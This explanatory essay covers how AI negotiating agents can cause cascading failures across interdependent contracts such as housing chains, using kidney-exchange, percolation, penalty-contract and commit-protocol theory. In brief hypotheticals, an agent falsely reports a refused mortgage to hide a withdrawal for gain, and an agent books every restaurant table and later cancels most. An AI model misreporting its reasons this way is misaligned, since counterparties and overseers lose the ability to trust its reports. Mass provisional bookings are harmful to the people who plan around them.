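# Coordination failures among AI agents negotiating interdependent contracts

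## What it means for one contract to depend on another

A contract depends on another when its value or feasibility depends on whether the parties to the other contract perform it. For example, a family may be able to buy a house only once its own home has sold. People and firms have begun to hand many kinds of negotiation to AI agents, each of which seeks the best deal for the person or firm it represents. When the contracts are interdependent, the failure of one can cause others to fail, including contracts between people who had no dealings with the parties to the first.

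Suppose Ann, a first-time buyer, has agreed to buy Bill's flat. Bill will use her money to buy Carol's house, Carol will use his to buy Dan's, and Dan will move in with his daughter instead of buying. Each has left the search, negotiation and paperwork to AI software. Three weeks before moving day, Bill's software finds a house much like Carol's for £5,000 less and drops Carol's. Ann still gets her flat, but Carol no longer has a buyer, so she cannot pay Dan, and he has no buyer either.

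An agent here is software that negotiates or acts for someone without approval of each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), Walmart's customers will be able either to approve every purchase or to let software buy on its own up to a spending limit. Only in the second case is the software an agent in the sense used here. Bill's agent might be a language-model agent, whose decisions come from a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, or a programmed negotiator, whose bargaining strategy somebody wrote or trained for one defined game, with no language model involved. Findings about one type may not hold for the other.

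Each of the three sales is a link. Bill's exit is a withdrawal, since he could still have gone through with the purchase. The loss of Carol's purchase from Dan is a cascade, the failure of further links because an earlier one failed. A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for the group than one it could have reached, and that results from choices made separately. Whether this case qualifies depends on the amounts involved. Suppose the move was worth £15,000 more to Carol and £12,000 more to Dan than their next best options, and the seller of Bill's new house had another buyer at the same price. Then Bill gains £5,000, Carol and Dan lose £27,000 between them, and the group is £22,000 worse off. If Bill had saved £30,000 instead, the group would have been £3,000 better off, and his withdrawal would not have caused a coordination failure, even though Carol and Dan would have lost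 just as much.

### Chains, cycles and branches

The four households form a chain with a first and a last party, and their sales depend on one another in two ways. Money passes up the chain, so Carol cannot pay Dan until Bill pays her. Empty houses pass down it, so if Dan changes his mind, Carol can still sell to Bill, but she will have nowhere to live and the sale will be worth much less to her. A failed sale therefore stops every sale above it, but stops the sales below it only if somebody refuses to move out without a home to go to.

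Suppose that Ann already owns a small flat and Dan wants to buy it. The last party then delivers to the first, so the chain becomes a cycle. If Bill withdraws, Carol cannot pay Dan, Dan cannot pay Ann, and Ann cannot pay Bill. Bill therefore has a reason to stay that he lacked in the chain, at least until he receives Ann's money. Kidney exchanges, in which patients swap willing donors who do not match them, are often cycles too.

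In a branching network, at least one contract depends on several others or has several depending on it. For example, Carol and her brother Ed might each need to sell a home before they can buy Dan's house together, and Dan might plan to spend the proceeds on a flat for himself and a shop for his daughter. How far a failure spreads through such a network depends heavily on which contract fails.

| Shape | Who drops out | Contracts that fail |
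|---|---|---|
| Chain | Ann | All three sales |
| Chain | Bill, as Carol's buyer | Bill's purchase from Carol and Carol's from Dan |
| Chain | Dan | Carol's purchase only, unless she then refuses to move out |
| Cycle | Anyone | All four sales |
| Branching network | The buyer of Ed's home | Ed's sale, the purchase of Dan's house, and Dan's purchases of the flat and the shop |
| Branching network | The seller of the shop | The purchase of the shop |

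### When a link fails, and why

The timing of a withdrawal matters as much as position. If Bill's agent withdraws while still comparing houses, before any agreement, Carol's agent has wasted some messages and moves on to the next buyer. If it withdraws after agreement but before performance, the losses are larger, because Carol has by then paid a surveyor and a solicitor and turned other buyers away, and Dan has done much the same.

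The worst time for a contract to fail is after someone has taken a step that can't be undone. Suppose Bill stays in the chain, Ann has moved into his flat, his furniture is in a van, and Carol's agent now declines to hand over her keys. Bill has already spent everything he was going to spend and given up every alternative. He can't cancel his own sale to limit the damage, because Ann lives in the flat. He has also lost his bargaining position, so Carol's agent could ask for another £10,000 for the keys, and he might well pay. If Carol refuses outright, the only remedy left is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action that can't be erased. She can return his deposit and pay for a hotel, which would help but still leave him without a house.

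Two devices address these dangers. A commitment is a promise that can be withdrawn only at a loss or not at all, such as one backed by a deposit that Bill forfeits if he leaves. Atomic execution means that either every link goes through or none does, so Bill cannot sell his home and then fail to get Carol's. It does not recover money already spent, such as the surveyor's fee. Commitments can also create a danger if they are made in the wrong order. If Bill's agent binds him to Carol before Ann's agent has bound her to Bill, Ann's exit leaves him owing a price he cannot pay. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, warn that in complex networks a few agents' commitments could cascade in this way and do far more harm than anyone planned.

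A link can fail because it becomes impossible, as when Bill's lender refuses the mortgage or the surveyor finds that Carol's house is subsiding. Sometimes a party withdraws for gain, as Bill did. Sometimes the parties deadlock, and the deal fails even though everyone wants it. For example, Bill's agent will not sign until Ann's has signed, Ann's will not sign without a moving date, and the date depends on Carol, who will not fix one until Bill signs. And sometimes parties protect themselves because they expect others to fail. If Carol's agent puts the chance of Bill leaving at one in three, it has good reason to keep a reserve buyer interested. When Bill's agent notices the reserve buyer, it has good reason to keep looking at other houses, which gives Carol's agent more reason to keep the reserve buyer.

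These failures can look identical to Carol, who sees only that Bill's agent has stopped answering, but they need very different remedies. The threat of losing a deposit makes it more expensive for Bill to withdraw for gain, but it cannot get him a mortgage, and it punishes him for his lender's decision. Deadlock requires a rule about who signs first, or atomic execution. When each side suspects that the other will withdraw, both need evidence that the other will stay, and a commitment can provide it only if the side receiving it believes it.

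Agents can deadlock even when their interests don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues use the word miscoordination for agents that share a goal and still fail to reach it. To demonstrate it, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to let emergency vehicles through by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Two house-buying agents could stall in much the same way if they had different built-in ideas of who signs first. Because the experimenters created the conflict on purpose and the models are now very old, the result shows that such a stall can happen, but not how often it would. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about agents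 with different goals, where greater capability may make outcomes worse. If they are right, better models will prevent some deadlocks but won't reduce withdrawals like Bill's, and may make them worse.

### Why a loyal agent can do harm

Bill's agent served him well, since he asked for a good house at a low price and got a cheaper one. No agent made an error, so this was not what *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, calls "cascading failures", in which one agent's error spreads through a system of connected agents. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict when the principals want different things.

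*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view from an easier case. It considers only agents that a single organisation controls, but still counts it as a distinct type of failure when agents with individually sensible objectives produce a poor result together. A single organisation can at least rewrite the objectives, whereas four households have nobody above them who could do so.

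Carol could offer Bill £6,000 to stay. That would beat his £5,000 saving, leave her £9,000 of her £15,000, and let Dan move. Under the definition that Hammond and colleagues use, the possibility of this payment makes the episode a conflict, because somebody could gain without anybody else losing. If no such payment were possible, staying in the chain would cost Bill £5,000 and the definition would not apply, although his departure would still leave the group £22,000 worse off. Arranging the payment would also be difficult. Carol's agent would have to hear of the rival house in time, estimate roughly what Bill would save, and believe that the house exists, even though Bill's agent has a reason to threaten to leave if the threat can bring in £6,000.

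Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. That question is sensible for a negotiation between two parties, but in a chain of contracts it leaves out Dan, who was never the other side. Bill's agent could have been perfectly courteous to Carol's without ever knowing that Dan existed.

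### What agents might change

Housing chains already collapse when people negotiate them, but agents would probably change the speed at which this happens. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. News of a withdrawal that now takes a fortnight to travel up a chain could reach the top before any principal noticed. A fast agent might also find a replacement buyer within hours, so it is unclear whether speed would spread failures faster than it repairs them.

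Software that handles thousands of deals at once can repeat a misjudgement in all of them, whereas a human estate agent who misjudges one seller spoils only one chain of sales.

Cancelling a provisional agreement can also harm people who have planned around it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and later cancels all but one. Bill's agent could similarly hold provisional offers on ten houses, leaving nine sellers to plan around a sale that would never happen. If sellers' agents come to expect this, they may stop relying on any offer.

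The last difference, which has no close human parallel, is that many agents may run on the same few underlying models. All four agents in the house move could then misread the same clause, or take the same bad news as a reason to pull out. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. Similarity might also help, since Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from one model may find it easier to reason about one another.

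These questions are all empirical. Records of kidney exchanges and English housing chains can show how linked deals fare when people manage them, but finding out whether AI agents do better or worse requires experiments on agents.

### Where agents already negotiate

The clearest present use is in procurement, the buying that firms do from their suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart has deployed language-model agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. The talks cover payment terms and price discounts (Procurement Magazine, 2026). *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues) explains that Walmart automated them because hiring enough buyers would have cost more than it brought in. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth had signed standard terms, often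 without negotiation. In the system the paper describes, the software negotiated with human suppliers, so only one side had an agent.

Firms give the software different amounts of freedom. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) found that Walmart's system agrees to restocking terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval, while a person approves the final deal at the shipping company Maersk. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom let software negotiate maintenance and operations contracts but leave critical decisions to staff.

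In these accounts, no supplier's deal depends on another's. Pactum's agents can negotiate with many suppliers at once, and Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* gives the company's own figure of 2,000, but simultaneous deals are not necessarily linked. They could still be connected more loosely. A supplier that accepts later payment from Walmart may have to pay its own suppliers later, and an agent that wins the same concession from hundreds of firms in one campaign could strain a whole tier of suppliers at once. This is conjecture, and the published accounts provide no way to test it.

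Liang and Xu's experiment has the same limit. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with one another 9,840 times and reached agreement in 98.9% of cases. Each negotiation covered a single contract between one buyer and one seller, so no agreement could fail because another did. One result is still relevant to chains of contracts. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group accepted none. A principal who learns that their agent has signed a losing contract has a reason to withdraw even without a better offer.

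## Theory: how one failure spreads and why a party withdraws

Liang and Xu's models reached agreement in 98.9% of their negotiations, each over a standalone contract. If ten contracts each had that chance of success and all ten had to succeed, the set would succeed about 90% of the time. At 90% per contract, it would succeed only 35% of the time. This arithmetic is the same for people and software, but the failure rate for AI agents has to come from evidence. Theory can also show when a party gains by withdrawing and how large a penalty would keep it in, provided the party calculates as the theory assumes.

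### How many links go through

The formulas come from kidney exchange, where a donor gives a kidney to a stranger on condition that the donor's own patient gets one from somebody else. *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2019) assigns each planned transplant a probability of going ahead and a weight equal to its value to the patient.

In a cycle, surgeons perform all the transplants at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out once his own patient had a kidney, and some other pair would have given a kidney away and received nothing. One failure therefore stops the whole cycle, and its expected value is

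(sum of the weights) × (product of all the success probabilities).

With three links, each of weight 1 and 90% likely to succeed, that is 3 × 0.729, or 2.19 transplants.

A chain starts with a donor who has no paired patient and asks for nothing in return. Each patient then receives a kidney before their paired donor gives one, so the transplants can happen one at a time, and a break halfway leaves the earlier patients with their kidneys. To find the expected number of transplants, Dickerson and colleagues multiply the number completed at each possible stopping point by the chance of stopping there, and add the results. For three links, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance of stopping after exactly one transplant is 9%, after two it is 8.1%, and all three go ahead 72.9% of the time, which gives 0.09 + 0.162 + 2.187, or 2.44. *Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty*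 (Bidkhori, Dickerson and colleagues, 2020) proves that a shorter sum gives the same answer. It multiplies each link's weight by the chance that the link and all earlier ones succeed, so the total here is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729.

| Links, each 90% likely to succeed | Expected completions, cycle | Expected completions, chain run step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.19 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 5.86 |
| 20 | 2.43 | 7.91 |

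At this success rate, adding a tenth link to a cycle leaves the expected number of completions unchanged, and each link after that lowers it. Adding links to a chain always raises the expected number a little, but it never reaches nine. Planned kidney transplants fail much more often than one time in ten, which makes long cycles even worse.

The position of the weak link also matters in a chain. Suppose two links are each 90% likely to succeed and one is 50% likely. The chain completes 2.12 links on average if the weak link is last, but 1.36 if it is first. A cycle of the same three links completes 1.22 on average wherever the weak link is.

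The step-by-step figure applies only if each party receives before it gives. In house sales, parties usually give first, so a break after Ann's purchase would leave Bill without a home. Bidkhori and colleagues note that some kidney exchanges cancel a whole chain when one link fails. Bill would probably want the same rule, and the lower figure for cycles would then apply to his chain too.

An agent choosing between linked deals needs to discount them for the risk of failure, and its choice depends heavily on what it is trying to maximise. In a transplant example from Bidkhori and colleagues, the swap with the highest face value, 10, has an 84% chance of producing nothing, so it is worth 1.6 on average. Another swap is worth 6.23 on average. A planner who cared most about the worst case would reject both and pick a chain whose first transplant is certain.

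### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the links' probabilities of success is correct only if the links fail independently. Four independent links, each 90% likely to succeed, all succeed 66% of the time. If the four links can fail only together, for example because one bank is lending to all the buyers, they all succeed 90% of the time. A single chain is therefore more likely to succeed when its links share one cause of failure than when each link has its own.

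Failures are much harder to repair when many chains share that cause. Take 100 chains of four links. If the links fail independently, about 34 chains fail on average, and there is practically no chance that all of them do. If every chain depends on the one bank, there is a 90% chance that none fail and a 10% chance that all 100 do. The average number of failures is lower, at 10, but Carol can look for another buyer if a third of the chains in town collapse, whereas nobody has the money to buy if all of them do.

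Dickerson and colleagues assume that separate cycles and chains fail independently, which is risky for agents that run on the same underlying model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) divide each agent's losses into a part specific to that agent and a part caused by a fault in the shared model. As the number of agents grows, the agent-specific parts average out, but the shared part does not. They measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose a shared fault costs every agent 100 and strikes 1% of the time. Leaving the separate errors aside, the average loss is 1 per agent. In the worst 5% of cases, the average is 20 per agent because the fault is present in one in five of them, and adding more agents does not reduce it.

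Using many different models would reduce this risk but not remove it, because agents also react to one another. In the monograph's simplest version, each agent adds a fixed share of its peers' average loss to its own losses. If that share is a half, the average loss doubles. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that if agents react to each other more strongly under stress, a large group can face a loss that does not average out, even when every agent runs a different model and suffers only independent shocks. The proofs show that such a risk can exist but not how large it is, because they use illustrative numbers, and Nagaraj and Lee say that estimating real ones is an open problem.

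### When failures spread through a network

The same monograph uses a result from percolation theory, the study of how far something spreads through a network when each connection carries it only some of the time. The result assumes that a failure starts with one agent picked at random and crosses each connection with the same probability, independently of the others. It also assumes that any two agents are equally likely to be connected and that the number of agents is very large.

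Under these assumptions, how far trouble spreads depends on the branching ratio, which is the average number of connections per agent multiplied by the probability that trouble crosses one. Suppose agents have five connections each on average. If trouble crosses a connection 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.5 and an outbreak reaches about two agents on average, counting the one where it began, however large the network. If trouble crosses 30% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the outbreak has a 58% chance of taking hold. If it does, it reaches 58% of all agents.

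Large outbreaks become possible when the branching ratio, β, exceeds 1. The share S of agents that a large outbreak reaches then solves S = 1 − e^(−βS), which gives 18% at a ratio of 1.1 and 80% at a ratio of 2. A network can therefore look safe for years and become dangerous after a small rise in the number of connections or the chance of transmission.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that splitting the agents into ten isolated groups limits an outbreak to a tenth of its former size, but only if it starts in one place. An attacker who strikes all ten groups at once can still cause a full-size outbreak, and a fault in a shared model would presumably do the same. They also conclude that agents can spread trouble by persuasion as well as through technical connections, and that under certain conditions the ratios for the two routes add. Two ratios of 0.6 are each below the threshold, but their total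 of 1.2 is above it.

The assumptions fit linked contracts only loosely. In a simple chain of house sales, a failure moving up the chain threatens one further sale at a time, so the ratio cannot exceed 1, and the damage stops at the first sale that survives or when the chain ends. The threshold matters where one party's failure threatens several others, as in a branching network. Real contracts also cluster by town and trade instead of forming at random. Most importantly, a single bad contact can be enough to bring down an agent in the percolation model. A firm that needs two different parts, each from a single supplier, cannot survive losing either supplier, but a firm with two suppliers of the same part can survive losing one.

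*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models manufacturing firms that each need several different inputs. A firm has several possible suppliers for each input, and each supply relationship works with some probability. The firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working relationship with at least one supplier that can itself produce.

When each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each, the model's threshold is a reliability of about 84% per relationship. At 85%, about 86% of firms can produce, however many layers of suppliers there are. At 80%, the share is 74% with five layers, 42% with ten and 1% with fourteen. Without backup suppliers, production in a very deep network almost certainly stops if relationships sometimes fail.

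Firms can spend money to make their supply relationships more reliable, and each weighs the cost against its own profit. Elliott and colleagues find that, for a range of costs and profits, these separate decisions leave the network at the threshold. A single planner would never leave it there, because a little more spending would bring a very large gain. This is a coordination failure even though no firm has broken a promise.

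A network in that position can collapse after a slight general fall in reliability, caused for example by weaker courts or tighter credit. AI agents could have a similar effect if they made every party a little quicker to leave for a better offer. The model cannot show whether they would, or whether any real market is near its threshold.

### What makes a withdrawal pay

So far this section has treated failure as a matter of chance, but Bill left Carol because he could save money. Suppose an agent gains 5 by leaving a set of contracts and pays a penalty of 3, while three other parties lose 4 each. The agent nets 2 by leaving, but the group loses 7, since the others lose 12 in total and the agent gains 5. The penalty does not affect the group's total because one member pays it to another.

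| Gain from leaving | Penalty | Agent's net result if it leaves | Does it leave? | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | +2 | Yes | −7 |
| 5 | 12 | −7 | No | 0 |
| 15 | 12 | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| 15 | 20 | −5 | No | 0, though leaving would have brought +3 |

A penalty of 12 deters the harmful withdrawal, which is worth 5 to the agent, but still allows one worth 15, which benefits the group. Any penalty between 5 and 15 would have had the same effect in these two cases. But because 12 equals what the others lose, the agent leaves only when the group as a whole gains, whatever the better offer is worth. A complete ban on withdrawal would have cost the group the net gain of 3 from the second withdrawal.

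### Contracts with a price for leaving

Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed a contract for software that negotiates on behalf of self-interested parties. The contract sets a price for the work and a penalty for each side, and either side can leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other. They called this leveled commitment because the size of the penalty determines how firmly a party is bound. A contract without penalties binds the parties very little, but high enough penalties make it as binding as an ordinary contract.

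One alternative is a contract that lists what happens in every possible event. Such lists quickly become unmanageable when the value of one deal depends on many others. They also give a party a reason to lie about events that only it can see. A penalty avoids both problems because a party can pay it and leave without having to prove anything.

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives the full analysis. In its main example, a buyer wants a task done and a seller can do it, and each will later receive one outside offer. The buyer's outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller's anything from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the seller expects to receive 55, so no binding contract can suit both.

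Now suppose the buyer and seller agree on a price of 52.5, with a withdrawal penalty of 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the seller. If each considered only its own outside offers, the buyer would leave for any price below 26.25, because that price plus the penalty is less than 52.5. The seller would leave for any price above 82.5, because it would still receive more than 52.5 after paying the penalty.

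Both have a reason to hold out for more. If the seller leaves first, the buyer is free without paying and collects 30. The seller would benefit in the same way if the buyer left first. When they must announce their decisions simultaneously, and both pay if both leave, the buyer's threshold falls to 20.50 and the seller's rises to 90.24. Neither can then do better by changing only its own threshold.

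An and Lesser (2011), in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, give a simpler formula for the case where both sides face the same penalty and the seller has to decide first. If the seller leaves, it gets its outside offer minus the penalty. If it stays, it gets the outside offer plus a penalty should the buyer leave, and the contract price otherwise. Comparing the two shows that the seller leaves only when its outside offer beats the contract price by more than

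penalty × (1 + p) / (1 − p),

where p is the chance that the buyer will leave. With a penalty of 10, the seller needs an improvement of 15 if that chance is 20%, and 30 if it is 50%. The buyer decides second, when there is nothing left to wait for, so it leaves whenever the saving exceeds the penalty.

This waiting can be a coordination failure in itself, leaving both sides worse off because neither withdraws. Suppose that, in the earlier contract at 52.5, the buyer has found an outside price of 22 and the seller an outside offer of 88. Neither figure reaches its threshold, so both stay. If the buyer left, it would pay 48.25 in total instead of 52.5, and the seller would end up with 114.25. Both would also be better off if the seller left.

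Even so, both sides gain on average from the contract. The buyer expects to pay 44.94 instead of 50, and the seller expects to receive 59.81 instead of 55. The contract survives about 65% of the time, when neither side has an offer good enough to justify the penalty. Without the contract, the buyer in those cases would have paid about 60 on average, and the seller would have received about 45. In the other 35%, at least one side has such an offer. A high withdrawal rate therefore does not by itself show that contracts are working badly.

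Sandholm and Lesser prove that the result extends beyond this example. If the outside offers have limits, both sides can improve on any binding contract when the buyer's outside price might turn out lower than what the seller expects to get elsewhere, or when the seller's outside offer might exceed what the buyer expects to pay elsewhere.

The proof needs three demanding assumptions: each side cares only about its average result, both know the odds, and the two outside offers are unrelated. A falling market breaks the third, because it gives the buyer a cheaper alternative and the seller a worse one at the same time. The second matters because, when both sides face uncertain offers, a party that misjudges the odds can choose a threshold that harms its partner as well as itself.

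*Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) gives methods that a programmed negotiator can use to compute the right threshold. The theory doesn't guarantee that a language-model agent would use that threshold. Simulations have since tested these contracts with programmed negotiators that deal with one another repeatedly.

The benefit can also disappear if the party left behind has given up its alternatives. Sandholm and Lesser analyse a seller who must turn down a sure offer before the buyer's outside price is known. If the seller's fallback is then worth no more than the average price the buyer pays elsewhere when it leaves, no penalty makes the contract better for both parties than a binding one. Carol is in roughly this position once she has sent her other buyers away, which is a reason for her penalty to rise as moving day approaches.

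### What changes in a chain

Leveled commitment is appealing for interdependent contracts because an agent can accept a deal that would lose money alone, look for the others that would make it worthwhile, and pay to leave if it doesn't find them. For example, Bill's agent could commit to buying Carol's house before selling his flat. Sandholm and Lesser also see an advantage in letting an agent make several offers and drop all but one, because this speeds up the search. The penalties would then have to cover what the other sellers lose by waiting.

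Sandholm and Lesser saw that in a web of contracts, one withdrawal can make another worthwhile, which can lead to more. Agents could leave and rejoin the same deals in an endless loop. Their remedy is a withdrawal penalty that grows with time, but their proofs cover only a single contract between two parties. Sandholm's work with Sikka and Norden extends the algorithms to contracts with more than two parties. A chain of separate contracts is a different problem, because Bill and Dan have no contract with each other.

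That gap matters when someone sets the penalty. Carol stands to lose £15,000 and Dan £12,000 if Bill leaves. Suppose Bill's contract obliges him to pay Carol £15,000, her full loss. If he finds a house that saves him £20,000, he leaves, pays her and keeps £5,000. Carol is no worse off and has no reason to object. Dan loses £12,000, and the group loses £7,000.

One way to close the gap is for each contract's penalty to include the penalties owed on the contracts that depend on it. Suppose Carol owes Dan £12,000 if she fails to buy, so that Bill's departure costs her £27,000 in total. A penalty of £27,000 covers her own loss and her payment to Dan, and it stops Bill from leaving to save £20,000. But to agree on the figure, Bill and Carol have to know what Dan would lose, and Dan has an incentive to exaggerate.

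The sums also grow quickly. Suppose ten parties follow the first in a chain, and each would lose £12,000 if a failure reached it. The first party would need to promise £120,000, the second £108,000, and so on down to £12,000 for the tenth. If they all had to pay these sums in advance as deposits, the total would be £660,000, although the loss could never exceed £120,000. The first party would pay the largest deposit, and in a housing chain that party is often a first-time buyer with little money to spare.

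Courts could in principle do some of this by letting Dan claim directly from Bill. Schwartz and Scott's *Third Party Beneficiaries and Contractual Networks* studies claims by members of business networks harmed by contracts they did not sign. It finds that courts uphold these claims when the contracting parties could probably have priced them and the outsider lost a substantial amount by relying on the deal. Dan may well meet the second condition, but he would struggle to meet the first if Bill's agent never knew he existed.

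Longer chains probably also make the waiting problem worse. Suppose that a party faces a penalty of 10, that any other party's exit would release it for free, and that each of the others has a 20% chance of leaving. With one other party, it will pay to leave only if an outside offer is at least 12.5 better than its contract. With three others, the offer must be at least 19.5 better. This rough calculation ignores that the others would wait longer too, which would reduce the effect. It suggests that a doomed chain could survive for some time while everyone in it keeps paying surveyors and solicitors. An and Lesser warn that calculating the best penalties may be intractable once there are more than two agents and more uncertainty.

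A penalty also deters only a party that can pay it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that cause more harm than they can afford to compensate. If an agent owes 12 for leaving but its principal has only 3, the real penalty is 3. An agent that gains 5 by leaving will therefore still leave, as it did before the penalty was raised. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for developers of the most advanced AI, reports that research on environmental damage has found strong evidence of this problem.

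That study favours compulsory insurance as a remedy for accidents. A party that cannot pay has no reason to buy cover voluntarily, but if the law requires it, the premiums make the party pay for its expected harm in advance. Withdrawal for gain is harder to insure because the party chooses it. If an insurer paid Bill's penalty whenever he found a cheaper house, he would withdraw more often. Insurance works better for failures Bill can't control, such as a refused mortgage.

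Combining it with deposits requires someone to tell the two kinds of failure apart. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for enforceable agreements between AI agents, the value of deposits and insurance depends on which events they cover, what evidence proves a claim, and whether the money is available. Bill's agent could report that the lender had refused when the agent had actually found a cheaper house, and Carol's agent has no way to check unless the lender confirms the refusal.

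## Theory: what a protocol can guarantee to several parties

A penalty makes it expensive to leave a set of contracts, but Bill still has no house if Ann already lives in his flat and Carol refuses to hand over her keys. To prevent this, the parties need a protocol, a set of rules that fixes who does what, in which order and by when. How much a protocol can guarantee depends mostly on whether the parties might cheat and on what they are exchanging.

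### When everyone follows the rules

Companies often need several databases to record a change together, for example when money leaves an account in one and arrives in another. The usual method is two-phase commit, which *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes. A computer called the coordinator asks every participant to prepare. A participant that can do its part saves its work permanently, replies that it is prepared, and from then on may not back out by itself. If all participants reply that they are prepared, the coordinator tells them to commit, which makes the change final. Otherwise it tells them to abort.

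This method would give the four households fully atomic execution. A coordinator would ask all four agents to prepare before anyone moved. If Dan's agent refused, the coordinator would call off all three sales, and everyone would still have a home.

The weak point is the coordinator. Suppose it crashes after all four agents have prepared but before any has heard the decision. Carol's agent cannot go ahead, because the coordinator may have decided to abort. It cannot look for another buyer either, because the coordinator may have decided to commit. All four have to wait until somebody repairs the coordinator. *Fast Commitment for Geo-Distributed Transactions via Decentralized Co-coordinators* (2023) notes that databases stuck this way keep their records locked, which holds up other work.

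Gray and Lamport's solution, called Paxos Commit, uses 2F + 1 coordinators and keeps running as long as F + 1 of them are working, so five coordinators can survive the loss of any two. Both methods allow for crashes and lost messages, but they assume that a participant that says it is prepared will commit when told to. That assumption is reasonable for databases under common management. Bill's agent, however, could report that it was prepared and then buy the cheaper house anyway, and extra coordinators would not prevent this.

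### Why strangers need a third party

Suppose two people who don't trust each other want to exchange digital items, such as a payment and a file. The exchange is fair if both get what they wanted or neither gets anything. No protocol can guarantee them a fair exchange. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in *Fair Exchange*, trace the proof to Even and Yacobi in 1980 and, independently, to Rabin in 1981.

The two parties send messages in turn, and at some point one can obtain the other's item while the other still needs one more message. The party that can obtain its item can then stop sending messages. Cutting the items into smaller pieces does not help, because some message must still complete one item before the other.

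The result assumes that either party may cheat and that they have no third party they both trust. It holds even if every message arrives on time. Pagnia and Gärtner showed in 1999 that when there is no limit on how long messages can take, an exchange can fail even if nobody cheats, because a party can't tell a slow partner from one that has crashed. Carol has this problem when Bill's agent stops answering.

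Larger groups can sometimes exchange digital items fairly without a single trusted party. Torabi Dashti and Mauw report that this is possible if fewer than a third of the parties cheat, messages arrive on time and every pair has a direct connection. A group of four could therefore tolerate one cheat but not two. Strangers rarely have good reason to assume that so few of them will cheat.

In ordinary trade, the courts act as the third party. They are less useful for electronic exchanges, according to Torabi Dashti and Mauw, because the parties may live under different laws and it may be impossible to trace the person behind an electronic agent.

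The simplest third party collects both items, checks them and passes them on. Using one for every exchange takes a lot of resources, so Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol for exchanging signatures that needs the third party only if somebody cheats or crashes. Such a third party must have power over the outcome. In the version that *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes, it can force a party that has received something to deliver its own share.

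Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, a separate survey with the same title, describe two sources of that power. The third party can sometimes produce the missing item. If the item is a signed contract, for example, it can issue a replacement that everyone has agreed to accept. It can also sometimes cancel what one side has already delivered, such as a card payment. They recommend that the owner of a cancellable item send it first. Bill should therefore pay before Carol hands over her keys, provided someone they both trust can reverse the payment.

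### A three-way swap under one secret

A blockchain can do much of the third party's job. It is a public record of who owns what, kept by many computers so that no single user can alter it. It can also run smart contracts, small programs that hold an asset and release it when someone meets a stated condition. The parties then have to trust the record and the program instead of a person.

*Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) starts with a trade among three people. A buyer with a minor cryptocurrency wants a car, the car's seller wants bitcoins, and a trader will exchange bitcoins for the minor currency. The buyer should pay the trader, the trader should pay the seller, and the seller should transfer the car's title to the buyer. Each asset is on a different blockchain.

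The buyer picks a secret number and publishes its hash, which lets anyone check the number but not work it out. Each person then locks an asset in a smart contract, which gives the asset to the intended recipient if they supply the secret before a deadline and otherwise returns it to its owner. Suppose it takes up to a day for one person to lock or claim an asset and the next to notice.

| By the end of | Step | Deadline for claiming the asset |
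|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The buyer locks the minor currency for the trader | Day 6 |
| Day 2 | The trader locks the bitcoins for the seller | Day 5 |
| Day 3 | The seller locks the car's title for the buyer | Day 4 |
| Day 4 | The buyer uses the secret to claim the title, which reveals it to the seller | |
| Day 5 | The seller uses the secret to claim the bitcoins, which reveals it to the trader | |
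| Day 6 | The trader uses the secret to claim the minor currency | |

The buyer can safely go first because nobody else has the secret. The trader loses the bitcoins only if the seller uses the secret, and the trader then has a day to use it too. The seller has the same protection against the buyer.

If anyone stops during the first three days, all the assets go back to their owners, and if someone stops later, only that person loses. For example, a seller who forgets to claim the bitcoins has given away a car for nothing, while the trader gets the bitcoins back. Herlihy calls the swap atomic, but here one transfer has gone through and another has not, so the execution is not atomic as defined earlier.

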